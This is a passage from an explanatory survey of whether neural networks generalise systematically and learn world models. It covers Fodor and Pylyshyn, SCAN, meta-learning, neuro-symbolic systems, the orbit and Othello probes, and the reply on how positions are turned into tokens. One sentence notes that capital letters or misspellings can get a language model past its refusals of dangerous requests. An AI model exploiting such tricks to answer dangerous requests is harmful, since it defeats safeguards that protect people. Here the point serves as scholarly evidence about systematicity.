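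None of the comparisons with people shows that a network and a person use the same mechanism. Many mechanisms give the same answers on regular words, so only the words on which they differ can distinguish them, and on those words the best matches are modest. The token version of the exemplar model agrees with GPT-J on 70 per cent of the *-ous* adjectives, where chance agreement would be 50 per cent. Two networks with the same design and training data can also agree on every real verb but rank the invented forms differently.

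Kirov and Cotterell could not say whether their network used one route or two, even though they had the network to examine, because its internal computations were too opaque. They preferred to call any system that picks up systematic patterns rule-governed, which avoids the dispute but leaves the mechanism unexplained. Similarly, Albright and Hayes's model fitted people's behavior better than the networks did, but that does not mean that English speakers have its rules in their minds.

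## Invented commands and new combinations of known words

Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued from this that the mind is not a neural network, or at least not in a way that matters to psychology. This debate is about systematic generalisation, the ability to apply a known rule or word correctly in combinations that did not appear in training, whereas the past-tense debate was about a single ending.

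### The argument from systematicity

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn start from the premise that language and thought are systematic, meaning that the ability to understand some sentences goes together with the ability to understand certain others. By contrast, a tourist who memorises a phrase book could learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers don't have gaps like that in their grammar, although they can have them in their vocabulary. Fodor and Pylyshyn think that thought is systematic too, even in animals. They would bet against finding an animal that can learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle but cannot learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger than the square.

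They argue that a theory of the mind has to explain this pattern, and that symbol systems do. Suppose the thought that John loves the girl consists of separate symbols for John, the girl and loving, in a certain arrangement. Anyone who can have that thought already has all the parts of the thought that the girl loves John. Similarly, a rule of reasoning that leads from "P and Q" to "P" depends only on the form of the expression, so it applies whatever P and Q are.

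A network does not guarantee this. One unit can stand for John loving the girl and another for the girl loving John, and the two units need not have anything in common. A designer could include both units every time, but that would stipulate the pattern without explaining it. A designer could also wire a network to work as a symbol system, as an ordinary computer runs programs on transistors. Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that the symbols would then explain the systematicity and the network would just be the hardware. They accept that the brain could be a network in this sense, and they never claimed that networks cannot behave systematically.

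### Replies to the argument

Symbol systems do not guarantee systematicity either. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, defend the 1988 argument but acknowledge that someone could write a grammar in which only John can be the subject of "loves". They answer that such a grammar needs an extra restriction, so a symbol system is systematic unless someone deliberately prevents it. This makes systematicity closer to an inductive bias of symbol systems than a guarantee.

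Another reply is to build networks with more structure. In the late 1980s Paul Smolensky proposed storing a thought as a combination of patterns for things (fillers) and patterns for the parts they play (roles). As a small illustration, let John be (1, 2), the girl (3, 1), the lover role (1, 1) and the beloved role (1, −1). Multiplying each number for John by each number for the lover role gives a grid with rows (1, 1) and (2, 2). The girl and the beloved role give rows (3, −3) and (1, −1). Adding the two grids produces the whole thought:

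| | | |
|---|---|---|
| John loves the girl | (4, −2) | (3, 1) |
| The girl loves John | (4, 2) | (3, −1) |

None of these numbers stands for John or the girl, but the network can still recover both. To find the lover in the top line, it multiplies each pair by the lover role and adds up the results. This gives 4 − 2 = 2 and 3 + 1 = 4, or (2, 4), which is John's pattern doubled. The same calculation with the beloved role gives (6, 2), the girl's pattern doubled. A network like this can represent "John loves the girl" if it can represent "the girl loves John", and vice versa. However, Smolensky built the roles into the design, so a defender of the 1988 argument can say that this is a symbol system running on a network.

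Some critics deny that people are as systematic as Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed. Rumelhart and McClelland pointed out that hardly anyone can follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", though it is grammatical. Fodor and Pylyshyn attributed this to limited memory, since people do better at such tasks with more time or with pencil and paper. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) note in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that people's knowledge of the world also interferes with their judgement of whether an argument is valid. These findings make human thought look less like logic, but none of them shows a person who can understand "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John".

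### Learning to jump twice

Lake and Baroni (2018) studied the question experimentally in *Generalization without Systematicity*. They created SCAN, a language of 13 words for commanding an imaginary agent, and trained networks to translate each command into a sequence of actions. The six actions are walk, look, run, jump, turn left and turn right. Since the language has a fixed grammar, each of its 20,910 commands has exactly one correct translation.

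In the command "jump opposite left after walk around left", "after" reverses the order, so the agent starts with "walk around left". "Around" means performing the action at each step of a full turn, so the agent turns left and walks, four times. "Opposite left" means turning left twice before acting, so the agent finishes with left turn, left turn, jump. The answer is 11 actions long. Someone who knows what each word does can work out any other command in the same way.

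Lake and Baroni used recurrent networks, the standard choice for translation at the time. These networks process a sequence one word at a time and keep a running summary of it. Lake and Baroni tried 180 configurations and trained each five times from different random weights. The table shows the best average accuracy on each test.

| What the test commands had in common | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
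| Nothing: a random 20 per cent of all commands | 99.8% |
| Longer answers (24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22) | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", which training commands contained only on its own | 90.3% |
| Combinations with "jump", which training commands contained only on its own | 1.2% |

Training the networks on just 4 per cent of the commands, about 840, was enough for about 93 per cent accuracy on the random test. But when the commands are split at random, the test contains little that is new, because nearly every part of a test command also appears in some training command.

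Stopping too early caused many, but not all, of the networks' errors on longer answers. When Lake and Baroni forced the networks to continue to the correct length, the best network's accuracy rose from 20.8 to 60.2 per cent.

The gap between "turn left" and "jump" is more revealing, because the two tests look alike. In both, the network learned a command by itself, and learned from other verbs what "twice", "around" and "and" do. But the action of turning left also occurs in the answers to "walk left" and many other commands, so the network had often used it in longer sequences during training. The jump action occurred only as the answer to "jump", and the network could not correctly answer "jump twice", even though it had learned "run twice" and "walk twice".

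The network's internal representations help explain the failure. Lake and Baroni compared the patterns it formed for different commands, using a scale on which 1 means that two patterns point in the same direction and 0 means that they are unrelated. "Run" scored 0.73 with "look" and 0.65 with "walk". The closest match for "jump" was "run", at 0.15. The network had not grouped "jump" with the other verbs, so what it had learned about them did not carry over. It also needed more examples with "jump" than a person who had grasped the rule would need. Training on eight combinations with "jump" raised accuracy on the rest to 38.3 per cent, and training on 32 raised it to 88.4 per cent.

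Even a network that did well on "turn left" made odd errors. It correctly translated "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". In a small translation experiment, another network learned that "I am daxy" is "je suis daxiste" in French, but translated only one of eight simple variations correctly. It translated all eight correctly with "tired", which had appeared in 80 different constructions in its training data.

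The "jump" test is arguably unfair, since a word that only ever appears alone gives little evidence that it behaves like "walk". Lake and Baroni raised this objection themselves. To avoid the problem, Loula and colleagues tested new arrangements of familiar words, such as "jump around right", in *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), and reached the same conclusion. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), Dessì and Baroni found that convolutional networks generalised better on SCAN than recurrent ones, though their mistakes followed no rule. In *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), Bastings, Baroni and colleagues found that networks that do well on SCAN do not necessarily succeed at the reverse task of reconstructing a command from its actions. A good SCAN score is therefore weak evidence of systematicity, and the failures apply to fairly small networks trained only on SCAN.

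### Practice with thousands of grammars

People who learn an invented language already know a real one. Meta-learning can give a network comparable experience by training it on many related tasks so that it gets better at learning the next one. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) used this idea to answer Fodor and Pylyshyn, and called their method meta-learning for compositionality.

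The tasks use invented words and coloured discs. In one grammar, "dax" might mean a red disc, "fep" a blue one and "zup" a green one, while "blicket" turns the disc before it into three and "wif" swaps what comes before and after it. The solved examples could include "dax blicket" (three reds) and "fep wif dax" (red, blue), with "zup" shown only by itself, like "jump" in SCAN. The network then has to translate "zup blicket wif dax" as one red disc followed by three green ones.

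The network is a standard transformer, and each input contains a question and all the solved examples. The training procedure adjusts the weights according to the answer, then moves on to another grammar, in which the same words may mean something else. Memorising that "dax" means red is therefore useless, so over 100,000 of these episodes the network learns to work out meanings from the examples in its input. After training, it handles new grammars by in-context learning.

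Lake and Baroni gave human participants the same kind of problem without such practice. All the grammars in the main comparison used the same three operations (swapping, repeating three times, and placing one disc between two copies of another) but assigned them to different words. Lake and Baroni compared seven models with the participants and reported that only the meta-trained network was both as systematic and as flexible as people. Purely symbolic models followed the rules too rigidly to reproduce the characteristic mistakes in human answers.

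Each side had an advantage in this comparison. The participants had used language all their lives but had not practised this puzzle, whereas the network had been trained on it 100,000 times and on nothing else. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, examined how much of the test was new. They found that 179 of the 200 validation grammars used a combination of operations that had already occurred in training, if one ignores which word names which operation or colour. The network still had to work out what each word meant, so it could not simply recall the answer, but it rarely faced an unfamiliar combination of operations.

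Woydt and colleagues also ran the published network ten times on every question. In the three worst of the 200 grammars, it answered only 41, 52 and 54 per cent correctly. In the worst, it kept confusing a word meaning "twice" with a word meaning "three times". The only example with the "twice" word also contained the "three times" word, but a careful person could have told them apart because several other examples clearly showed what "three times" looked like. These three results show little about the network's average accuracy, but they are evidence against the idea that it had learned a general procedure for finding rules, since such a procedure should work on an easy grammar whichever words it contains.

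Every training grammar had exactly four colour words and three operations, and no operation could produce more than eight discs. Goodale and Mascarenhas found that the network performed poorly on rules even slightly different from the ones it had practised. They also argue that good performance would not settle the 1988 question, because Lake and Baroni never show why their training should make a network systematic. An engineer may be content with a network that reliably behaves systematically, even without knowing why, and for that purpose the poor results on unfamiliar rules are the more damaging objection.

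### Training a bias into a network

Meta-learning can also install a particular inductive bias. In Bayesian statistics, a learner's bias takes the form of a prior, a probability for each hypothesis before any evidence comes in. The learner then weighs each hypothesis h against the data d by the rule

P(h | d) ∝ P(d | h) × P(h),

so a hypothesis gains support by fitting the data and by having been plausible to begin with. Suppose the data are the strings *ab*, *aabb* and *aaabbb*. "Some *a*s followed by the same number of *b*s" and "some *a*s followed by some *b*s" both allow all three strings. A prior that favours languages with counting will strengthen the case for the more specific hypothesis. Symbolic models can state such a prior explicitly, but an ordinary network has no place to write it down.

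In work published in 2025, Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths gave a network a prior by meta-training it on artificial languages chosen to reflect that prior. They used model-agnostic meta-learning, which differs from Lake and Baroni's method because the network's weights change for each new language. The procedure starts from a common set of weights, trains briefly on examples of one language and measures how well the resulting network handles further strings from it. It then adjusts the starting weights so that the same brief training would have produced a better result. Repeating this over many languages produces starting weights from which the network can learn a new language from a few examples.

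Griffiths and colleagues describe how the resulting network can learn symbolic formal languages from small numbers of examples, which had seemed to require a symbolic learner. When McCoy and Griffiths later trained it on English, it also had some advantage with more deeply nested sentences. Nobody changed the architecture or wrote any rules into it. *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* points to a formal connection between this kind of training and Bayesian inference, with the training tasks serving as the prior.

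It is less certain what the network has acquired. Goodale and others (2025), cited by Goodale and Mascarenhas, argue that this training can give a network a useful mechanism, such as a counter, without giving it the specific prior the researchers intended. A network with a counter would learn the *aabb* language quickly whether or not it had that prior. To tell whether it did, researchers would need languages that the prior ranks differently but that are equally easy for a network that can count.

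Training a bias into a network is a practical way to extend it, because changing the practice tasks is easier than inventing a new architecture. But the bias is stored in the weights with everything else the network has learned. A Bayesian modeller can read the prior probability of each language directly from the model, whereas a researcher using McCoy and Griffiths's method has to infer it from how the network learns.

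### Do language models meet the old standards?

In their 2025 article, Griffiths, Lake, McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Taylor Webb argue that modern networks now show the three abilities that people once took as evidence for symbols in the mind. These are combining known elements, producing an open-ended variety of new structures, and having strong enough biases to learn from few examples. Several of the results they rely on come from their own earlier work, including both kinds of meta-learning above.

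Language models can produce combinations that are unlikely to have occurred in training, such as a Shakespearean poem proving that there are infinitely many primes. They can also produce new sentence structures. In an analysis of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, about 67 per cent of the model's sentences had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data shared. Random errors would also produce new structures, but most of GPT-2's new sentences were grammatical. Language models can also learn quickly, through in-context learning.

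Capital letters or misspellings can lead a language model to respond unsafely to a dangerous request, which is the kind of piecemeal behaviour Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind. Image generators sometimes attach a property to the wrong object. Language models learn from trillions of words, whereas a person needs an estimated 10 to 100 million, and models trained on a human-sized amount are much less impressive. Training a new architecture on perfectly systematic data does not make it systematic.

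They also concede that these abilities appear only in networks trained on the products of symbolic systems, such as language, mathematics and computer code. They therefore suggest that grammar and logic describe the problem a mind has to solve, while something like a neural network describes how the mind solves it, approximately. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who infers symbols in the head from systematic behaviour alone, but a weaker one to Fodor and Pylyshyn, who wanted to know why minds without systematicity do not occur. If a network is systematic because its training data were, different data could have produced a network that is not.

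### Networks joined to written rules

Many researchers have tried to combine neural and symbolic approaches. In *Neuro-symbolic Models in AI* (2025), Lappin divides these hybrid systems into those that insert symbolic structure into a network and those that keep a network and a symbolic program as separate modules.

Inserting structure has helped only a little in most of the cases Lappin reviews. Adding grammatical trees to BERT and RoBERTa, two transformers for processing text, usually improved accuracy by 1 to 2 per cent, and such gains tend to shrink as the ordinary network gets more training data. The improvement was larger in one medical case, where researchers added handcrafted knowledge to a network that outlines aneurysms in brain images. The overlap between the network's outline and the correct one, as a share of the area the two cover together, rose from 0.916 to 0.968, which removed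 more than half of the remaining error. Lappin doubts that such networks are easier to interpret, since the inserted knowledge passes through the same opaque calculations as everything else.

Lappin finds separate modules more promising. In one system, a network labels the contents of images, and a logic program learns explicit rules from those labels. For recognising valid sudoku grids, this system needed much less training data than a network alone and handled rotated images better. In another system, GPT-4o translated planning problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities, into a form that a conventional optimisation program could solve. GPT-4o did far better with the program than without it, but a smaller model, Llama 3.1 70B, did not do well even with the program. Lappin calls the advantage of separate modules a conjecture, and two language models are too few to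 establish it.

The separate design makes some errors easy to repair, as they were in expert systems, because a person can read the sudoku rules and correct one. But the rules operate on labels from the network, so if it mistakes a 7 for a 1, the system will apply the rules correctly to the wrong digit.

### Puzzles with unstated rules

Griffiths and colleagues call for tests that differ from anything in the training data, such as puzzles on coloured grids. The best-known of these puzzles are the ARC-AGI tests run by the ARC Prize Foundation. In the original version, the solver sees a few pairs of grids, before and after an unstated change, and has to apply the same change to a new grid.

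François Chollet reported in December 2024 that OpenAI's o3 model had scored highly on the original test, which he created. Griffiths and colleagues cite his report as one sign that networks are getting better at human-like reasoning.

A high score does not show whether a model found the rule behind each puzzle or reached the right grid some other way. Griffiths and colleagues suggest comparing people and networks on more than accuracy, including their mistakes, their uncertainty and what they can put into words. Even with these comparisons, two systems can give all the same answers but reach them in different ways.

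Goodale and Mascarenhas illustrate this problem with a very small language. It has two names, *a* and *b*, one relation, *R*, and four sentences: *aRa*, *aRb*, *bRa* and *bRb*. One program could store the four sentences as a list, and another could build them from their parts. Both would answer every question about the language correctly. But if someone added a third name, *c*, the program that builds sentences from parts would need only one new entry to cover all nine sentences, while the list would need five.

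## Planetary orbits predicted without the law of gravity

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves around the sun in an ellipse. With his geometry, astronomers could predict precisely where a planet would be, but they could not explain why its orbit had that shape. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of force that also explains tides and falling objects. Kepler's geometry and Newton's law give nearly the same predictions for a single planet, just as a stored list of sentences and a small grammar can give the same answers about a tiny language. But only Newton's law can answer a new question, such as how hard the sun pulls on the planet.

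In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave a neural network Kepler's task of predicting planetary orbits and tested whether it had also learned Newton's law of gravity. A foundation model is a large pretrained network that people adapt to many other tasks. The researchers wanted to know whether theirs had learned a world model, an internal representation of the states and laws that generate the data. For orbits, the state consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and Newton's laws determine how the bodies move.

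### Training on simulated solar systems

Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. They recorded each body's position either weekly or every six months. They ignored the planets' pull on each other, which is very small.

To turn positions into tokens, they cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins. The coordinates ran from −50 to 50 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the sun), so each bin was about two million kilometres wide. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 20 billion tokens to predict the next position.

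The network predicted orbits in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. R² measures how much of the variation in the data the predictions account for, and 1 is perfect. The network's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the planet's last position when predicting one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller when predicting a hundred steps ahead.

### Fine-tuning on forces

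Newton's law gives the strength of the pull between two bodies as

F = G × m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The force on a planet points toward the sun. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned their network to output this force for the planets of our own solar system, giving it the true force at 1 per cent of the points. If the network had organised what it learned about orbits around Newton's law, it should have needed only a few examples. But its predictions were poor, even though the direction of the force at any point is just the direction from the planet to the sun.

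The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict only the strength of the force, using about 10,000 systems of one planet and one star. To see what law its answers followed, they used symbolic regression, a computer search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. The search could combine masses and distance using addition, multiplication, reciprocals, exponentials, sines and cosines, more operations than Newton's law requires. They ran it on five random samples of the network's predictions.

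| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

None of these is a plausible law of gravity, and three of them don't include the distance at all. For comparison, Vafa and colleagues built a very simple model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities. It predicted the force at a new point from the two labelled points with the most similar states. The same search recovered Newton's law from this model's predictions in all five samples. This model had no physics built in either, so the labelled examples were enough for a learner that compared orbits by their true states.

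Vafa and colleagues write that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. This slightly overstates what the five formulas show, because all the samples came from one fine-tuned network and one test set, and symbolic regression returns a formula even when the numbers do not follow one. The formulas are better evidence that the predictions followed no simple law than that the network contained five different laws.

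The comparison model also had an advantage because it received the planet's mass directly. The transformer saw only positions, and it could not work out a light planet's mass from these because the orbit hardly depends on it. Vafa and colleagues reduced the problem by adding two labelled points from each test system to the training data. The masses within a system stay the same, so the network only had to learn how the force changes with distance. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, so both bodies moved noticeably. For that network the search returned m₁/e^r, which is still not Newton's law.

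A smaller test covered three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received the positions in five solar systems and 10 of the 450 force values for each system, without being told that the values were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. The models' training text contains plenty of Newtonian physics, but being able to state the law of gravity evidently did not ensure that they would recognise it in a column of numbers. Five solar systems is a small sample, however, and newer models may do better.

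### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one of many quantities that depend on the state, so Vafa and colleagues designed a more general test, the inductive bias probe. They fine-tune copies of a network on many small datasets and study how the copies extrapolate to unlabelled inputs. These extrapolations are evidence of the network's inductive bias. The test examines only the network's behaviour, not its internal activations.

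Since a small dataset allows several correct extrapolations, the probe does not measure accuracy. It uses two other measures:

- Respecting state is how often the network gives the same prediction for two inputs in the same state.
- Distinguishing state is 1 minus how often it gives the same prediction for two inputs in different states.

Here is a made-up example. An agent starts at position 1 on a line, and each input is a list of its moves. "Right" and "right, stay" both take it to position 2, while "right, right" and "right, right, stay" both take it to position 3. That makes four inputs in two states. A researcher assigns each position a label of 0 or 1, fine-tunes a copy of the network on a few examples with those labels, and records its predictions for the four inputs. She does this four times, with a new copy and new labels each time:

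| Labels of positions 2 and 3 | right | right, stay | right, right | right, right, stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row contains two pairs of inputs in the same state, eight in total. The predictions match in six of them, so the score for respecting state is 6/8 = 0.75. Each row also contains four pairs of inputs in different states, 16 in total. The predictions match in none of these pairs in the top row, two in each of the middle rows and all four in the bottom row, so the score for distinguishing state is 1 − 8/16 = 0.5.

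A perfect learner would score 1 for respecting state but only 0.5 for distinguishing it, because the two positions have the same label in half of the rows. A network that always predicts 0 would score 1 for respecting state but 0 for distinguishing it. Random guessing would average 0.5 on both. A network therefore has to do well on both measures. Vafa and colleagues rescale their published scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is the score of an uninformative model.

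Orbits have continuous states, so the researchers used a version of the probe that measures how similar the predictions are. They fine-tuned the orbit network on 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of the true state. The fine-tuned network often gave similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

### Othello boards with the same legal moves

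Vafa and colleagues also tested networks on two simpler worlds. One was an agent moving along a line, as in the example above but with up to five positions. The other was Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The networks' only input was the list of squares where players had placed discs, so they had to infer the rest of the board from it.

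The researchers compared a transformer with two older recurrent networks (a simple one and an LSTM) and two newer designs, Mamba and Mamba-2. After training, all five predicted legal moves every time on the line and at least 99 per cent of the time in Othello, but they did much worse on the inductive bias probe.

| Network | Line: respecting | Line: distinguishing | Othello: respecting | Othello: distinguishing |
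|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The line in this table has five positions. The networks did well with only two positions, but their scores fell as the number increased.

To find out what the networks were using instead of the full state, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a Mamba network to output the whole Othello board. It often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the right one. The transformer's distinguishing score was 0.46 when two different boards had the same legal moves and 0.63 when they did not. All five networks had this gap, both in Othello and on the line.

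This makes sense because the networks only had to predict the next move, and the same prediction works for two boards with the same legal moves. On the line, the agent can go left, stay or go right from any of the three middle positions, so a network can always predict legal moves without telling these positions apart. But some of the gap in Othello may have another cause, because boards with the same legal moves are probably alike in other ways too.

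A network can represent the board in Othello without using it to generalise to a new task, so this finding is consistent with earlier research on Othello that had seemed to contradict it. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a transformer with 25 million weights that also made legal moves more than 99 per cent of the time. Researchers could read the board from its activations with a linear probe, which computes a quantity as a weighted sum of the activations.

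Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain why the network would represent some squares better than others. They traced the training corrections that affect what the network represents at a given point in a game to three sources: its error on the very next move, its errors on later moves that use the same activations, and the sharing of weights across all points in the game. For squares that don't affect the next legal move, they could not distinguish the influence of the next-move error from zero, but the other two influences were positive. The network therefore still learns these squares, but less reliably. This refines the finding of Vafa and colleagues, since the network does not discard everything irrelevant to the next move.

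The Othello results are also puzzling. Vafa and colleagues trained networks to answer questions about the board, such as whether black or white has more discs. The transformer pretrained on Othello moves got this right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for one starting from random weights, so pretraining clearly taught it something useful about the board. On the inductive bias probe, however, the pretrained transformer scored about the same as the other for respecting state (0.70 and 0.71), and lower for distinguishing it (0.62 and 0.84).

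The probe gives every board an unrelated random label, so a network that treats similar boards alike will score lower on distinguishing state. But treating similar boards alike is useful for most real questions, including which player has more discs. The researchers report a strong correlation between probe scores and accuracy on these questions but omit its sign. The correlation computed from their published figures for all ten networks, five of them pretrained, is negative. It depends heavily on one untrained recurrent network with an extreme score, so it is weak evidence about whether the probe predicts performance on new tasks.

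### Why 7,000 bins make a poor map

In February 2026, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues at Stanford published *From Kepler to Newton*, a reply to the orbit experiment. They asked which inductive biases the transformer lacked, and started with how Vafa and colleagues had turned positions into tokens.

The transformer represents each bin as a list of 768 numbers, which are random before training. Bin 3,500 therefore starts out no more similar to bin 3,501 than to bin 12, and the network has to learn from the orbits which bins are neighbours. Liu and colleagues took the trained network that Vafa's group had released and tried to read each bin's position from its 768 numbers with a linear probe, which reached an R² of about 0.86. The network had learned roughly where the bins were, but not their fine order, and a circular orbit turned into four fuzzy clouds. The force depends on the distance to the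 sun, which is hard to work out accurately from such imprecise positions.

They studied the problem in smaller networks trained on simple waves. With V bins and D training tokens, the error of the map was approximately

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15.

Doubling the number of bins multiplies the error by about 2.5, while doubling the data divides it by about 2.2. Twice as many bins therefore require more than twice as much data to produce an equally good map. In larger experiments, adding data helped less and less, and using longer lists of numbers for each bin hardly helped at all. Cutting the number of bins from 7,000 to 128 greatly improved the map, but such wide bins make the predictions less precise.

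The alternative is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, so that nearby positions have similar inputs from the start. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found it worked less well than bins. Liu and colleagues traced this to errors building up. To predict a long orbit, the network uses its own predictions as input for the next ones, so a small error leads to a larger one. Their simulated planets often crashed into the sun or flew away. Bins limit this drift because every prediction has to fall in one of them.

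They solved this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, which forced the network to make good predictions from slightly wrong inputs. With a moderate amount of noise, networks that used continuous coordinates predicted orbits better than the best networks with bins, whatever the amount of training data. Without noise, they could do worse when there was a lot of data, which may be why Vafa and colleagues, who had 20 billion tokens, preferred bins.

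### Two positions or a hundred

Continuous coordinates and noise improved the predictions, but the network still did not represent the force precisely. Liu and colleagues then changed how many past positions it could use. Newton's laws determine a planet's next position from its current position and velocity, and two recent positions are enough to estimate the velocity. For a short time step,

next ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (time step)².

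In the simulations, the star is at (0, 0), and the planet accelerates toward it at 1/r², where r is the distance between them. The time step is 0.2. Suppose the planet is now at (1, 0) and was previously at (0.980, −0.199). Without the acceleration, it would continue in a straight line to (1.020, 0.199). The acceleration is (−1, 0), and multiplying it by 0.2² = 0.04 moves the prediction to (0.980, 0.199), which is on the circular orbit. A network given only two positions has to calculate something equivalent to this acceleration to predict well. With 100 positions, it can instead work out the ellipse and continue along it.

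Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look for both kinds of information. For the ellipse, they probed for its length, its width and a vector that gives its direction and how elongated it is. The table shows the R² for each kind of network.

| Past positions available | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network with two positions represented the force almost perfectly, as Newton's approach requires, and the network with 100 represented the ellipse almost perfectly, as Kepler's does. The network with 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately. Liu and colleagues think this is because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. That is plausible, since the formula above roughly doubles any error in the current position when it predicts the next one.

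### What the reply settles

The reply is good evidence that the failure came from particular design choices and not from neural networks in general. Liu and colleagues still used transformers, and trained them without the law of gravity or labelled forces. Other researchers have succeeded by building much more physical structure into the network. *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026) contrasts the orbit transformer with a network designed to represent bodies and the forces between each pair, a design that makes it possible to recover the law.

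However, Liu and colleagues did not repeat the test that the original network had failed. Vafa and colleagues had tested how their network behaved after fine-tuning, but Liu and colleagues describe the result as a failure to represent forces internally. A linear probe can show that the activations contain information about the force, but not that the network uses it to predict the next position. To find out, the researchers would have to change the represented force and see whether the prediction changes accordingly. The network with 100 positions also still represents the force fairly well, with an R² of 0.9, though less precisely than it represents the ellipse.

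Their simulated world was also simpler. Every star had the same mass, so the acceleration depended only on the planet's position. In the original data from Vafa and colleagues, the heaviest stars could have ten times the mass of the lightest. A network would need at least three positions to estimate how strongly a star pulls, so a limit of two would not have been enough.

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, came closer to a direct comparison. They trained transformers of almost the same size as the original, also with 7,000 bins, and fine-tuned them on 25 force labels per orbit. They then scored how well the predicted forces lined up with the true ones, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A network with ordinary next-token training scored 0.337. One that predicted positions relative to the star, with an extra training objective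 about how its representations change over time, scored 0.544. This is still far from Newton's law, and the improvement was measured in a single pretraining run.

The results also show that a network can get better at predicting orbits while following a physical law less closely. A planet's angular momentum, which depends on its mass, speed and distance from the star, should stay constant. In the networks that used relative positions, adding the extra objective reduced the average squared error in position from 0.203 to 0.140 but increased the drift in angular momentum from 0.45 to 0.73.

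A network can also fail to apply a law because it has inferred the system's state incorrectly. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained six video generators on objects hanging from a shaking ceiling, with no physical laws in the training objective. A real pendulum takes about 7 per cent longer to swing at 60 degrees than at 10 degrees, and five of the six generators reproduced this effect. But when one of the best, Hunyuan, was given a single picture of an object held at 60 degrees, it produced a video in which the object stayed still. Given two seconds of video of a real swing, it continued the motion with the right timing, so it had learned the regularity but could not recover the state from one picture. The orbit network may have had a similar problem, since its map of space was too poor to give accurate distances.

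It is also debatable whether a network trained only on orbits ought to learn Newton's law. In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a blog post about the reply, Liu argues that several world models can fit the same data. People can predict where a ball will land without solving Newton's equations, and Kepler's ellipses are an efficient way to predict the orbit of a single planet. Liu suggests training on more varied tasks, including chaotic systems where no simple curve fits the motion. His argument is a reasonable defence of the network as a predictor, but extending the network to three bodies that pull on one another requires the forces, because the bodies no longer follow fixed ellipses.

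Some researchers try to design networks whose results people can read. *Distilling neural networks into equations to predict planetary instability* (2026) describes one that people can turn into equations. The equations then replace the network, because they generalise more reliably beyond the training data. Researchers must still choose a suitable set of possible equations, using their knowledge of physics.

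The researchers who ran these orbit experiments also knew the right answer, so they could label the true forces, recognise a nonsensical formula and choose a context of two positions, which is all Newton's laws require. Researchers already use predictive networks to study new chemical compounds and unfamiliar proteins, according to MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* In that work, they may not know which quantities to look for, and prediction error alone could mislead them. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the network with the lowest error represented the force less precisely than one with a higher error.

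## Pneumonia, asthma and the difference between association and cause

Predicting a patient's outcome can change it, unlike predicting a planet's orbit, because doctors use predictions to choose treatments. In the mid-1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh trained a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients would die. It was among their most accurate models, but they decided not to use it on patients after a simpler program found a worrying pattern in the same kind of records.

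### Which patients can go home?

Doctors treat mild pneumonia at home with antibiotics and admit more serious cases to hospital. Hospital care is far more expensive, and it exposes patients to other infections. The project's goal was therefore to find as many patients as possible who would be safe at home.

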